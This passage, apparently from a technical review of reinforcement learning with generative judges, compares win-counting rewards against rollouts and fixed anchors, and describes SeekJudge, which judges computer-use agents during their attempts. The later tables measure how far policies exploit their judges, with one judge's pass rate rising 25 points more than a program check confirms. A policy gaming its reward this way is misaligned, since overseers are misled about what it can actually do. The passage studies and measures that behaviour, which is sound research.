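*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies with generative judges that compare two answers, and computed rewards by counting wins. The usual method instead uses the probability that the judge assigns to naming a given answer as the winner. After the judge has reasoned to a conclusion, that probability is often close to 0 or 1, so it hardly separates a narrow win from a clear one.

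In one version, the judge compares the rollouts for a prompt with each other. In the other, it compares each rollout with a fixed set of *anchors*, answers written in advance by a reference model. A rollout that beats five of eight anchors earns a reward of five times a constant. With m rollouts and n anchors, the judge makes m × n comparisons.

Anchors don't always save money. Sixteen rollouts and eight anchors need 128 comparisons, slightly more than the 120 needed to compare every pair of rollouts. Four anchors would need 64. The advantage grows with the size of the group. For 64 rollouts, eight anchors require 512 comparisons, while comparing every pair requires 2,016. The paper gives a lower count for ranking m rollouts among themselves, on the order of m log m comparisons, which is what an efficient sorting method would require. By that count, anchors save calls only if there are very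 few of them.

The table gives results for a Llama 8B policy that reasons before it answers, with an 8B judge.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional preference model | 33.2% | 42.0% |
| Judge's probability | 35.8% | 41.2% |
| Wins against other rollouts | 38.7% | 46.4% |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4% | 47.8% |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3% | 48.6% |

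Counting wins produced most of the improvement. Using eight votes for every comparison required about eight times as much judging and added 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.8 on MATH-500. Adding more anchors also helped at first, but with as many as 256 the results levelled off or fell slightly.

Unlike LatentGRM's accuracy figures, these results come from trained policies, and the gains on maths suggest that the policies weren't only learning to score well with a judge. But the results are final scores, so they don't show how long the gains would last. Fixed anchors may also cause a problem in a long run, because if the policy improves until every rollout beats every anchor, all the rewards tie and the policy can learn nothing more from that prompt. Comparing rollouts with each other avoids this, because the standard rises as the policy improves.

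### Judging while the policy is still working

SeekJudge, built by Wan and colleagues, shortens the wait for a score by starting work before an attempt ends. The policies it judges carry out tasks on a computer, such as editing a slide, and take a screenshot after each click or keystroke, so each attempt leaves a long series of screenshots to work through. SeekJudge divides this work among four roles, all played by one 9B model. During the attempt, one role describes what changed at each step and another identifies what the policy clicked on. Once the attempt is over, a third role reads these notes, asks the fourth about particular screenshots, and then scores the attempt.

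The note-taking doesn't depend on what happens later, so SeekJudge does it while the computer carries out the policy's next actions and the GPUs would otherwise be idle. In each round of interaction, this cut the time not spent on the policy's or the computer's own work from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds, and the whole round from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds, or 17%. As with Xie and colleagues' classifier, the percentage saving was much smaller for the whole run than for judging. The judge still processes as many tokens as before.

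A judge of written answers needs the whole answer before it can grade, because a sentence near the end may contradict the beginning. But it can grade finished rollouts while the policy is still generating others, which saves the most time when some answers are much longer than the rest.

Wan and colleagues also tested whether policies learned to exploit the judge. They used tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which a program checks whether each task succeeded. Over 75 training steps, they recorded how often the judge and the program each accepted the policy's attempts. The table gives the increase in each rate, in percentage points, for a Qwen3-VL-8B policy, averaged over three kinds of task. It also includes two competing judges.

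| Training judge | Rise in judge's pass rate | Rise in program's pass rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |

CUAJudge looked like the best of the three by training reward alone, but five-sixths of its apparent gain did not show up in the program's checks. Policies trained with SeekJudge also had a higher success rate on unfamiliar tasks than policies trained on the program's verdicts, by an average of 3.3 points across two models and three kinds of task.

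The difference column is only an approximate measure of exploitation, because programs can be wrong about whether a task succeeded. A person who reviewed 71 disagreements between such programs and another model-based judge sided with the judge on 48. SeekJudge also agrees with the program partly because the researchers fitted the formula that combines its scores to about 1,000 attempts that the same program had marked. With a formula fitted to other data, a policy trained with SeekJudge on one kind of task still beat the one trained on the program's verdicts, but by 6.1 points instead of 8.4.

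Seventy-five steps is also a short test, less than half the time that Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge policy took to peak.
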